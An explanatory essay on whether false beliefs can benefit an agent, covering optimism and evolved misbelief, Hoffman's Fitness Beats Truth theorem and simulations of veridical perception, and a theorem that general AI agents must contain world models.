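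Small errors in belief do especially little harm. An agent who faces varied decisions, with all thresholds equally likely, loses (q − p)²/2 on average by acting on a credence of q when the real chance is p. Suppose optimism also gives her a pleasure of 0.1 × (q − p). An error of 0.1 then brings a pleasure of 0.01 and a loss of 0.005. At an error of 0.2 the two are equal, and any larger error leaves her worse off. Brunnermeier and Parker find that this pattern is typical. A little optimism usually makes an agent better off, because the pleasure grows in proportion to a small error while the loss grows with its square. In their investment example, people whose beliefs are best for their well-being take bigger risks than accurate investors, or bet the opposite way. They may also buy lottery-like assets that lose money on average.

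The formula leaves out disappointment. The prospector who was certain of oil and finds none gets −50, the same as if she had expected the worst. If her disappointment hurt as much as her hope had pleased her, the case for optimism would be much weaker. Some people lower their expectations for this reason.

Her goals also have to include anticipation. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that accurate beliefs are best if only the final outcome counts. The prospector's original table leaves anticipation out, so it gives no value to hoping for oil. But expected utility theory allows her to care about how pleasant her evenings are, and if she does, her own beliefs are part of what she is trying to improve.

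Beliefs that give pleasure without affecting any decisions are harder to find. *In Defence of False Beliefs*, an essay on a rationality forum, gives the example of a teenager who is overjoyed to think that a classmate loves him, and claims that this belief usually has little effect on decisions. A commenter replied that the effect is large, because someone who is wrongly convinced of it will probably behave in ways that put the classmate off. The essay's other example is Gina, who believes that a benevolent being called Galactus watches over her. She works as hard and reasons as well as her unbelieving friend, but is happier. People whose comforting belief never affects what they do would lose nothing by it, but Gina is invented, so her example can't show how common they are.

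### Better safe than sorry

A popular argument that false beliefs can be useful starts from the fact that some mistakes are much worse than others. An animal that wrongly takes food to be poisonous misses a meal, while one that wrongly takes it to be safe may die. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed this idea in 2000 as error management theory. They argued that natural selection favours minds that tend to make the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes overall.

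The argument supports cautious behaviour, which doesn't require a false belief. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away lowers its utility by 1, and staying lowers it by 100 if there is a predator. It should run whenever its credence in a predator is above 0.01. At a credence of 0.05, staying has an expected loss of 5, so it runs. Nineteen times out of twenty there is no predator, as its credence implies. It has made no error, and it would gain nothing by becoming certain of a predator.

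McKay and Dennett make the same point about crossing a road. We look both ways even when we are almost sure that nothing is coming. This shows that we believe a car might be coming, not that we believe one is. If we had to bet our lives on whether a car was coming, we would bet that the road was clear.

A false belief also spoils other decisions. Suppose the animal can give up 20 units of utility to build a barrier that saves it 100 if there is a predator. Building is worthwhile only if its credence that there is a predator is above 0.2. With a credence of 0.05, it runs and doesn't build, and both choices are right. If it were certain there was a predator, it would still run, but it would also build the barrier and lose 15 units on average.

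However, some agents can't hold a credence of 0.05, or can't weigh it against the consequences quickly enough to act. A simple animal may have only two internal states, one that makes it run and one that doesn't. If natural selection has made the first state occur whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.01, we could say either that the animal often falsely believes there is a predator or that it correctly registers that there might be one. While the state only controls running, the animal's behaviour doesn't favour either description. If the same state also makes it build barriers, the first description fits better, and the false belief makes the animal waste effort on barriers when no predator is there.

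Natural selection may also have to build on existing traits. The evolutionary biologist Dominic Johnson and the psychologist Jesse Bering suggested that a belief in gods who punish wrongdoing was useful because it stopped people from cheating when they might be caught. McKay and Dennett object that an accurate estimate of the risk, combined with a cautious policy, would work as well. But they accept that evolution may have had no easy way to produce that combination. If people already tended to believe in unseen agents, building on that tendency might have been simpler.

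### What would count as an evolved misbelief?

McKay and Dennett call any false belief a misbelief. They ask whether people have evolved to hold some misbeliefs because holding them was an advantage. To qualify, a misbelief has to meet three conditions:

- It must have been useful regularly in the evolutionary past. Harry's false belief about his departure time, which would have kept him off a doomed plane, was useful only by luck.
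- A cautious policy must not explain the behaviour equally well without the belief.
- The misbelief itself must have been useful, and not only the system that produced it.

They explain the third condition with a smoke detector. It makes sense to buy a detector that gives some false alarms, since a missed fire is much worse. But no individual false alarm makes anyone better off, and a detector that caught every fire with no false alarms would be better still. Similarly, a tendency to overrate one's chances could be useful overall because it leads people to try things, even if every failed attempt is a pure loss.

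Most of the candidates fail at least one condition.

| Candidate | Possible benefit | Why McKay and Dennett reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating dangers | Avoids the more costly mistake | A cautious policy is enough |
| Delusions | Comfort in a crisis | Comfort isn't the same as having more descendants |
| Belief in watching gods | Deters risky cheating | Probably a by-product of minds that readily detect agents, with weak evidence that the belief itself changes behaviour |
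| Believing one's own lies | Makes a liar more convincing | No direct evidence |
| Belief in a placebo | Helps recovery | A modern trick played on a system that evolved to respond to real signs of safety |

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that liars benefit from believing their own lies. In a preliminary study, McKay and colleagues had strangers talk briefly and then play a game that required trust. When players could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to pick people who scored high on self-deception, the reverse of what Trivers's idea suggests.

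McKay and Dennett accept only positive illusions as useful false beliefs. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or one's family. They cite a study in which 95% of people judged their partner more favourably than the average partner, on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86% of parents rated their own child above average for good qualities. Such beliefs may keep couples together while their children are young, and make parents more willing to care for them. A parent whose child really is exceptional gets the same benefit from believing it, so the benefit doesn't depend on the belief being false. People may therefore have evolved a tendency to believe such things with or without evidence.

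### The evidence on positive illusions

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people typically see themselves too favourably, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. Surveys show that people think well of themselves. In one that Bénabou and Tirole cite, 94% of college professors thought they were better than their average colleague.

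Such a survey doesn't show that the professors benefit from their opinion, or even that they reason badly. Suppose 30% of people have an ability of 0.8 and the rest have 0.4, so that the average is 0.52. The less able all receive bad news about their ability, but nine in ten of them forget it. Anyone who remembers no bad news, and allows for the chance that she forgot some, will estimate her ability at 0.53. So 93% of people put themselves slightly above the average without making any mistake in reasoning. Most of them overrate themselves a little, but the most able underrate themselves by more, and the errors average out to zero.

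Psychologists test whether illusions are good for people by comparing how much people overrate themselves with how well they are doing. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues combined 299 samples, totalling 126,916 people, in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2018). They found that people who overrated themselves tended to be better adjusted, as measured by life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, and depression. This held for both sexes and across ages, generations and cultures.

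With so many people studied, there is little doubt that the two are correlated, but it is less clear that overrating yourself makes you happier. Replication Index, a blog that criticises psychological research, points out that the positive results come from studies in which people rated their own well-being. Someone who describes her talents too favourably may do the same with her happiness. The blog also finds no significant correlation in one of Taylor's own studies, which compared people's illusions with their mental health as rated by their peers.

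A favourable self-view may also be deserved. If a student who does well on a reasoning test thinks highly of her reasoning, any benefit she gets from that view comes from a true belief. To separate these possibilities, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues tested accurate, favourable and inflated self-views against one another in five studies, reported in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* They describe the earlier findings as mixed and even contradictory.

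McKay and Dennett rely more on evidence about physical health. Their main example is a 1980s study of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Two thirds had died by the end of the study. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms, time since diagnosis and how healthy the men said they were. This is a large difference, and the optimists were in fact too optimistic. But the researchers didn't assign the men their beliefs, and some men may have accepted death because they could tell they were declining in ways that the questions about health missed.

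*Self enhancement and physical health* (Sedikides, 2022), which presents the first meta-analysis of the subject, describes it as still unclear whether people who overrate themselves are physically healthier. Being content is also different from having descendants, as McKay and Dennett themselves stress when they reject delusions as evolved misbeliefs. The parents who thought their children above average were more satisfied with parenthood, but nobody has shown that they raised more surviving children. Positive illusions are the best candidate for an evolved misbelief, but the case for them is far from proved.

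### Choosing a useful falsehood

Even if some false beliefs are useful, an agent may not be able to adopt them on purpose. The philosopher Allen Wood claims that nobody can stably hold a belief for its benefits while knowing it is false. David Velleman similarly thinks that once we notice a belief doesn't match the truth, it starts to change or we reclassify it as an illusion.

Lane (2010), in *The Ethics of False Belief*, doubts this. He describes a man who sincerely denies that 13 is unlucky but goes to some expense to avoid a room on the thirteenth floor. Lane thinks the man does believe 13 is unlucky. But the man may instead have what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, an automatic reaction that can conflict with belief. For example, people may tremble on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon without believing they are about to fall. In any case, the man didn't pick his superstition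 because it would do him good, so the example hardly shows that people can choose beliefs for their benefits.

Suppose the prospector could avoid the problem by paying a hypnotist to make her certain there is oil and forget the visit. If she enjoys anticipation, she can calculate from her present credence of 0.3 that this would raise her well-being by 47.5. Expected utility theory would then recommend the hypnosis if drilling were the only decision her credence affected.

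But she will use the new credence for everything else too. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that costs 90 and pays 100 if there is oil. By her new credence she expects to gain 10, so she buys it, although by the real chances she loses 60 on average. Even with the pleasure of looking forward to the prize, the purchase lowers her well-being by 25, and two such tickets would more than cancel what she gained from the hypnotist. She would also refuse to pay for a survey, because she would already be sure there was oil. A hope that she enjoyed but never acted on would be safer, but on Velleman's account it would be closer to imagining than to believing.

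Bénabou and Tirole's student also has to know the truth to choose the right false belief. She should believe that her chance is 0.67 if it is really 0.4, but she can't work this out unless she knows it is 0.4. One commenter on *In Defence of False Beliefs* suggests copying the beliefs that make other people successful. Another answers that many successful people have strange beliefs, and it is very hard to tell whether they succeeded because of these beliefs or in spite of them. It is usually much easier to check whether a belief predicts things correctly.

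Parents and teachers sometimes try to choose encouraging beliefs for others, but they can easily choose badly. The psychologist Carol Dweck and her colleagues found that students worked harder and got better grades after learning that intelligence can grow with effort. Students who were told they were particularly intelligent did worse than students who weren't told this. Both messages were meant to encourage, and the results didn't depend on which was true.

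Another commenter on the essay suggests that natural selection might have given people useful illusions without anyone choosing them. But selection would have kept these illusions because they helped people's ancestors reproduce. Someone who has other goals, or lives in different conditions, can't assume that these illusions will help her.

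## Does selection for success produce accurate perception?

Natural selection shaped people's senses as well as their beliefs about themselves, and it favoured traits that helped their ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those traits made perception accurate. Vision scientists have usually reasoned that more accurate senses are more useful, so evolution has made ours largely accurate. In his classic book *Vision* (1982), David Marr described visual systems as gradually evolving to represent more objective aspects of the world.

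The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman rejects the assumption that selection for success produces accurate perception. On his interface theory of perception, what we see is like a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be blue and rectangular, but the file has no colour or shape. The icon is useful partly because it hides the computer's inner workings. Hoffman thinks that the objects we see, and even space and time, may guide our behaviour in the same way without resembling anything in the world.

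### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, gives a mathematical argument for Hoffman's view. In its model, two animals compete for territories or food. Neither can observe directly what is on offer. Each has only a sensory state, such as a smell, which any of several states of the world may have caused. The animals know how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to cause each sensory state, and how much fitness it would bring them. Fitness here is a score that determines how many offspring an animal leaves.

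Both animals can therefore work out how probable each state of the world is, given what they sense, but they use these probabilities differently.

- Truth: for each sensory state on offer, the animal finds the likeliest state of the world. It then picks the option whose likeliest state has the highest fitness.
- Fitness-only: for each sensory state on offer, the animal averages the fitness of all the states of the world, weighted by their probabilities. It then picks the option with the highest average.

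Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two sensory states, which we can call a sweet smell and a sour smell.

| Food | How common it is | Chance that it smells sweet | Chance that it smells sour | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

If a food smells sweet, the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. If it smells sour, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The Truth animal takes the sweet food to be B, with a fitness of 4, and the sour food to be C, with a fitness of 3. It therefore eats the sweet food.

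The Fitness-only animal calculates the averages:

Sweet: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5

Sour: (1 × 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 3)/5 = 6.6

An animal that goes by expected payoff eats the sour food and does better than the Truth animal, because a sour smell is more likely than other smells to come from food A, which is rare but very nourishing. The Truth animal ignores A because A is never the most likely source of what it smells.

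The theorem says how often this kind of thing should happen. Let n be the number of sensory states an animal can have. Over all possible fitness functions and all possible prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1)

Strict domination means that, in a very large population, Fitness-only animals eventually drive Truth animals to extinction. The bound is 0.5 for 5 sensory states, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101. With only 2 states, as in the food example, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

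The proof starts from the definition of the Fitness-only animal, whose favourite option has the highest average fitness. The Truth animal's favourite can't have a higher one, so if their favourites differ, Fitness-only does better. If they share a favourite, one of them has to take the second-best option, and Fitness-only may not dominate. To find how often they share a favourite, Prakash and colleagues divide the n ways of sharing one by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing sensory states. This gives 2/(n − 1), and subtracting it from 1 gives the bound.

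The second part of the proof is weak because it treats the two animals' favourites as independent. Both animals use the same probabilities and fitness values, so they will often agree. If each sensory state can have only one cause, the most likely state of the world is certain, so the two animals always choose alike, however many sensory states they have, and the bound fails.

Prakash and colleagues allow fitness to vary arbitrarily from one state of the world to the next. If similar states have similar fitness, an animal loses less by relying on its best guess about the state of the world when each of its sensory states covers a narrower range. More detailed senses would then make the two strategies perform more similarly, whereas the bound suggests that such senses make Truth more likely to die out.

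### Maximising expected fitness

The first part of the proof is sound, but it is already familiar to decision theorists. If we read "utility" for "fitness", the Fitness-only animal maximises expected utility, so no other way of choosing can have a higher expected utility. A prospector whose credence in oil is 0.4 should drill, since that is above her threshold of one third. If she followed the Truth strategy, she would reason that the plot is probably dry, treat drilling as worth −50 and decide not to drill.

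Her mistake would be throwing away information, not caring too much about the truth. The Truth strategy starts with a full set of probabilities and then discards everything except the likeliest state. An animal that does this has less accurate credences as well as less food. We can measure the accuracy of its credences in A, B and C when it smells something sour by adding up their Brier penalties. The Fitness-only animal keeps its credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and expects a total penalty of 0.56. If it instead followed the Truth strategy and became certain of C, the expected penalty would rise to 0.8.

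Prakash and colleagues define Truth as choosing the most likely state because this gives an animal the best chance of picking the true one, and because it is a standard method in models of vision. They also point out that we see things as being one particular way, not as several possibilities at once. But an animal that sees one thing can still allow for others when it acts, just as we look both ways before crossing a road that seems empty.

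Their more interesting reply is that the Fitness-only animal's probabilities are only a device for comparing the two strategies fairly. They doubt that perception involves estimating the state of the world at all. On their view, an animal doesn't have to know anything about the foods and could simply be born liking sour smells more than sweet ones. The published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) therefore claims only that, if perception does involve estimating the state of the world, a strategy that ignores those estimates and seeks only fitness does better.

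That would work as long as the foods kept the same value. Suppose the animal has eaten enough A for now, so that the fitness of A falls from 20 to 2. The sweet food is now worth 47/13, or about 3.6, and the sour food is worth 3, but an animal born liking sour smells still eats the sour food. To switch, it would need to know that sour food is quite likely to be A, or something equivalent.

Prakash and colleagues say that the theorem also covers changing fitness functions, because both animals face the same function at any given moment. This is true of the Fitness-only animal they define, which knows the current fitness of every food and recalculates its averages. But it can recalculate them only because it has accurate probabilities for the foods, so its strategy depends on the truth even though it is supposed to work without it.

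### A frog with two needs

The theorem assumes that both animals have the same senses and compares how they choose. Interface theory also depends on a claim about which senses evolve. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate this with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools, where the eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough.

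Suppose the frog can see pools in only two colours. If suitable pools look green and pools that are too fresh or too salty look red, it will always lay its eggs in the right place. If the saltier half of the pools look green and the fresher half look red, it will often lay them in the wrong place. Psychologists call perception veridical if it preserves real differences in the world. The second way of seeing is veridical in the sense that it keeps the pools in order of saltiness. The first way isn't, because it gives the same colour to pools at opposite extremes, but it serves the frog better.

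Hoffman and his colleagues found the same pattern in computer simulations. According to *The Interface Theory of Perception*, veridical perceptions were never fitter than non-veridical ones "of equal complexity" that were tuned to fitness, and were usually less fit. The condition of equal complexity matters because a frog that saw enough colours could tell all the pools apart and still lay its eggs in the right one.

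But the frog also has to eat. The most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water, and a frog whose vision is tuned to egg-laying can't find them, because fresh pools and very salty ones both look red. Changing needs cause the same problem even with a single resource. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, an animal's senses are perfectly tuned to the amount it needs on Wednesday. On Thursday it needs 75 units, but it can't tell 75 from 25, which is far too little.

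Hoffman and Singh (2012) considered whether serving several needs would make perception more truthful. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open until someone modelled it.

### Evolving agents with many goals

Berke and colleagues did so with a genetic algorithm, a computer simulation in which a population of agents reproduces with mutations. They kept the basic design of the earlier simulations that had supported interface theory, and changed the number of goals. It works as follows:

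1. A resource comes in eleven amounts, and each agent sees every amount as either red or green. The 1,000 agents start with random colourings.
2. In each round, an agent has one goal, which determines how much each amount is worth to it. It is offered between two and eleven of the amounts. It knows its current goal, works out which colour is worth more on average, and takes something of that colour.
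3. After 100 rounds, agents leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff. The offspring inherit their parent's colouring, except that each of the eleven colours has a 0.1% chance of flipping.
4. This continues for 1,500 generations.

An agent's colouring never changes during its life, whatever its goal. Berke and colleagues count a colouring as veridical if one colour covers every amount below some threshold and the other covers every amount above it. Only about 1% of possible colourings meet this condition. Berke and colleagues excluded goals for which more is always better or always worse, since an interface tuned to such a goal would be veridical anyway.

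They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of goals and recorded how often a veridical colouring was the most common one at the end.

| Number of goals | Simulations in which a veridical colouring won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | Most |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one goal, the result is much like Hoffman's. Even the 8% are mostly cases in which the best amounts happened to lie near one end of the scale.

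Perception can become veridical in animals with only two needs, if these differ enough, as the frog's do. Berke and colleagues' earlier agents needed hundreds of goals because the goals were chosen at random and many were nearly the same. In further simulations, they gave agents only two goals and varied how similar these were. A veridical colouring won in about 10% of simulations when the two payoff curves overlapped almost completely, in 91% when they overlapped by half, and in all of them when they overlapped by only a tenth.

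Veridical colourings do well because similar amounts tend to have similar payoffs, whatever the goal. An agent that sees red can predict its payoff fairly well if "red" covers only neighbouring amounts, but much less well if "red" covers both extremes, unless it has the one goal for which the extremes are equally good or bad. Berke and colleagues point out that without this regularity, if payoffs were scattered at random along the scale, no colouring would have an advantage.

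Veridical perception in these simulations is still very crude. With 2,000 goals, 82% of agents ended up dividing the eleven amounts into a block of five and a block of six, so they could only tell "less" from "more". The simulations show that varied goals favour keeping amounts in the right order, but they can't show how much detail an animal should perceive.

### Which differences an animal has to perceive

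In the 2026 preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva answers this question mathematically. An encoding is a rule that gives each state of the world one percept, such as a colour. As in the simulations, the encoding stays the same for every task, but the animal's response to a percept can vary with the task. When several states share a percept, the animal's best estimate of what it will get is their average value. The risk is the average squared error of these estimates over all states and tasks.

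Dalla Riva proves that the risk depends only on which pairs of states share a percept. To calculate it:

1. Take two states that share a percept. Find the difference between their values on each task, square it, and average the squares over the tasks, giving more weight to tasks that come up more often.
2. Multiply this by the probabilities of the two states, and divide by the total probability of all the states that share the percept.
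3. Do the same for every other pair that shares a percept, and add up the results.

Suppose the frog's pools are fresh, brackish or salty, each with a probability of one third. A brackish pool is worth 6 for laying eggs, and a fresh pool is worth 6 for finding food. All other values are 0. If the frog sees fresh and salty pools as the same colour, their values differ by 0 when it lays eggs and by 6 when it looks for food. If the two tasks are equally common, the average squared difference is (0 + 36)/2 = 18. We multiply this by the product of the two pools' probabilities (⅓ × ⅓) and divide by their sum (⅔), which gives a risk of 3. The other cases work in the same way.

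| Pools that look the same | Eggs only | Eggs and food equally often | Food twice as often as eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and salty | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Brackish and salty | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Fresh and brackish | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the frog only lays eggs and sees only two colours, it does best when fresh and salty pools look the same, which is Hoffman's interface. Once it also has to eat, any encoding that makes two of the three kinds of pool look the same leads to errors, so only a frog that can tell all three apart has a risk of 0.

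In general, an encoding has zero risk if and only if it never gives the same percept to two states that differ in value on at least one task the animal has some chance of facing. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding ecologically veridical, though it doesn't have to capture the whole truth. If two pools differ only in a mineral that has no effect on eggs, food or anything else the frog cares about, the frog loses nothing by seeing them as the same. A new task can add to the differences an animal needs to perceive but never removes any, much as a wider range of decisions penalises more of the errors in an agent's credences.

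Dalla Riva presents Hoffman's theorem as the special case of a single task. This is broadly right, but the table shows a weaker result than "fitness beats truth". A frog that only lays eggs does equally well whether it sees all three kinds of pool as different or sees fresh and salty pools as the same. Having only one task removes the pressure towards veridical perception but creates none against it. The interface does better only if the frog can't see a third colour, or if seeing it uses energy the frog needs for something else.

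### From the best encoding to the one that evolves

An encoding may be best for an animal and still not evolve. In Dalla Riva's model of evolution, expected fitness falls in proportion to risk, so selection lowers the population's average risk in each generation, while mutations tend to raise it. The population settles on the best encoding it can reach through the available mutations.

Selection also fails to preserve differences that hardly matter. Dalla Riva simulated populations of 500 agents with eleven states of the world and eleven percepts, enough to tell every state apart. The share of agents that did so depended on how much the two states closest in value differed. When they differed substantially (an average squared difference of about 1), some 63% of agents ended up perceiving every state as different. When the difference was about 0.22, only around 17% did, and in the four other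 sets of tasks, where it was below 0.05, almost none did. The number of tasks per generation had little effect.

The average risk of the agents with less accurate perception was about the same as that of the most accurate population, and if anything slightly lower, because the states they confused were worth nearly the same to them. If we knew only how successful these agents were, we couldn't tell how accurately they perceived the world. We could infer only that they were unlikely to confuse states when the difference mattered to them.

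### When is an interface enough?

An animal with few goals may need no more than an interface. Berke and colleagues give the example of a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung. A person, by contrast, might want a tree branch as firewood, a walking stick, a weapon or a mast, and each use depends on different properties. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues similarly that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. An animal landing on an uneven surface or catching moving prey has to choose among countless possible movements, all of which depend on where things are, and a mistake at any moment can kill it. Worden also claims that many animals' sense of space is close to the best their sense organs allow. This claim is less secure than his argument that animals need a good sense of space, because it relies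 partly on informal observation, such as how precisely insects land.

The case for veridical perception also assumes that an animal's perception stays the same when its goals change. If a frog's perception changed with its goals, it would need only two colours to have a risk of 0 on both tasks. Fresh and salty pools would look the same when it was ready to lay, and brackish and salty pools would look the same when it was hungry.

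Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Some experiments have seemed to show that people's circumstances change what they see. In one, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill steeper. But the effect disappeared when the experimenters gave participants another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that their judgments had reflected guesses about the experiment's purpose. Psychologists still disagree about how far goals can influence perception, and Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on perception being fixed.

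Even if perception changes with an animal's goals, this helps interface theory less than it seems to. The frog that switches between two ways of seeing the pools needs eyes that respond differently to all three kinds, or it could not have both ways of seeing them. Its nervous system must preserve the differences that matter for its goals somewhere, whether or not the frog sees them all at once.

Limited capacity is a more lasting obstacle to accuracy. Every extra percept needs nerve cells, which need energy. If the frog really can see only two colours, it must confuse some pools that matter to it. The table shows that the best way to group the pools depends on how the frog spends its time. If it looks for food twice as often as it lays eggs, brackish and salty pools should look the same, which keeps the pools in order. If it mostly lays eggs, the interface is still better. Dalla Riva expects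 a bird of prey to be very good at detecting movement and poor at telling the textures of still objects apart, because it hunts things that move.

Hoffman's boldest claim, that space and objects are no more real than icons, doesn't follow from any of this. Each model assumes a world with certain features, such as amounts of a resource, and is used to test whether agents will come to perceive them. The results therefore can't show whether our own world has the features that we perceive. Berke and colleagues also can't refute Hoffman on this point, because they assume the scale of amounts that their agents learn to see.

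The models do support a narrower conclusion about people. We have many goals, we see things in much the same way whichever goal we are pursuing, and we can perceive far more detail than two colours could convey. Selection should therefore have given us senses that preserve most of the differences that regularly affected our ancestors' survival and reproduction. This argument gives us no reason to expect our senses to register differences that never had such an effect. Dalla Riva's formula doesn't depend on evolution, so it applies equally to an artificial neural network whose training reduces the same kind of error.

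## Must a capable artificial agent have an accurate model of its world?

The designers of an artificial agent can give it a world model, which predicts the result of each action in each state, and have it plan by comparing those predictions. They can also train a policy directly, without a model, by rewarding actions that work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations, because an agent can sense the world itself instead of consulting a model of it. Agents trained without an explicit model have since learned a wide range of tasks, which seems to support him. If he is right, an agent could be highly capable without having anything like accurate beliefs.

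Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. However its designers trained it, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment works.

### Reading the world off an agent's choices

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other.

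Suppose a robot works on a hillside. When it tries the steep track from its depot, it reaches the ridge with probability 0.3. Otherwise it ends up somewhere else, and it can always get back to the depot and try again.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n such sub-goals, where n is the goal's depth. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

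An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof uses goals with two incompatible alternatives, such as these:

- Press the left button, then try the steep track ten times and reach the ridge at most k times.
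- Press the right button, then try the steep track ten times and reach the ridge more than k times.

The robot can't change its odds on the track, so it should press the button that gives it the better chance. The chance of at most two successes in ten is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. Under the best policy, the robot therefore presses the right button when k is 2 and the left button when k is 3. Someone who knows nothing about the hillside can raise k from 0, see the robot switch buttons at 3, and estimate that the track works 3/10 of the time.

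An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could press the left button when k is 2, because its 38% chance of success is slightly more than 0.6 × 62%. The estimate would then be 0.2. But the robot couldn't press left when k is 1, because it would succeed only 15% of the time.

Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete world model. Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. If P is the real probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem says that

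|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.5, this gives the following limits on the error.

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

An agent with long enough goals must have an accurate model of its world, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as it could.

Under the theorem, an agent needs to know less about rare events. Suppose each trip up the track carries a 1% risk of a rockfall. Over 25 trips there is a 78% chance of no rockfall, so a robot that thought rockfalls were impossible would still press the right button every time. The mistake would affect its choices only on goals of at least 69 trips, when a rockfall becomes more likely than not. An agent that is good at fairly short goals may therefore know nothing about a risk that would ruin it in the long run.

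### Agents with fewer goals

Suppose the robot cares only about where it will be after its next step. It needs to know which of two tracks is more likely to lead to the ridge, but not how likely each is to lead there. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that studying a policy that is optimal only for the next step cannot narrow the range of possible values for a transition probability. Any such policy would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, and there the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

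An agent with a single long-term goal is an intermediate case. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much information such an agent's optimal policy holds about its environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, the amount is 20 × log₂5, or about 46 bits, which is what it takes to pick one action in each state. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same everywhere. A full world model, by comparison, has to give a probability for each of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions. The agent's policy has to fit its environment, but it may be of little use for predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently.

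### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They then gave each agent either-or goals and compared the model they recovered with the real environment. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

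| Depth of goals | 500 steps of experience | 10,000 steps of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point, because questioning an agent can't reveal more than it has learned. In ten thousand steps, an agent observes each action in each state roughly 100 times, and a frequency based on 100 observations is often off by about 0.03. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably in what the agents had learned.

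Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. But they all planned with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that we can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but leaves open whether agents trained without a model develop one. Richens and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that such agents may learn implicit models and even begin to plan.

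### Are the goals just bets?

The goals in the proof look a lot like questions about probability. Pressing the left button is a bet that the robot will reach the ridge at most k times, and it is unsurprising that an agent who bets well on every transition knows their probabilities. Ramsey and Savage measured credences in much the same way, by finding where an agent switches from one bet to another.

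However, Ramsey and Savage asked only that the agent's preferences be consistent, so their method finds what the agent believes, true or not. Richens and colleagues require the agent to succeed, and assume nothing about its rationality. That is how they get from an agent's choices to facts about its environment. (If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model, the same method recovers that model, with any mistakes it contains.)

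The objection still has some force, because few real tasks involve counting successes on a track. Richens and colleagues answer that the proof needs only a small set of goals, and that many other sets would probably do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) supports this with simpler goals. The robot might have to choose between reaching the ridge on its next attempt and failing s times in a row. With a success probability of 0.3, three failures in a row (34%) are more likely than one success, but four (24%) are less likely. If the robot bets on failure when s is three and on success when s is four, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. These goals are closer to ordinary tasks, although each is still a choice between two bets.

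The original theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes shows that an agent that does choose at random still needs a model as long as its failure rate is below one half. Above that, the proof fails, because a robot that chose a button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success while knowing nothing about the track.

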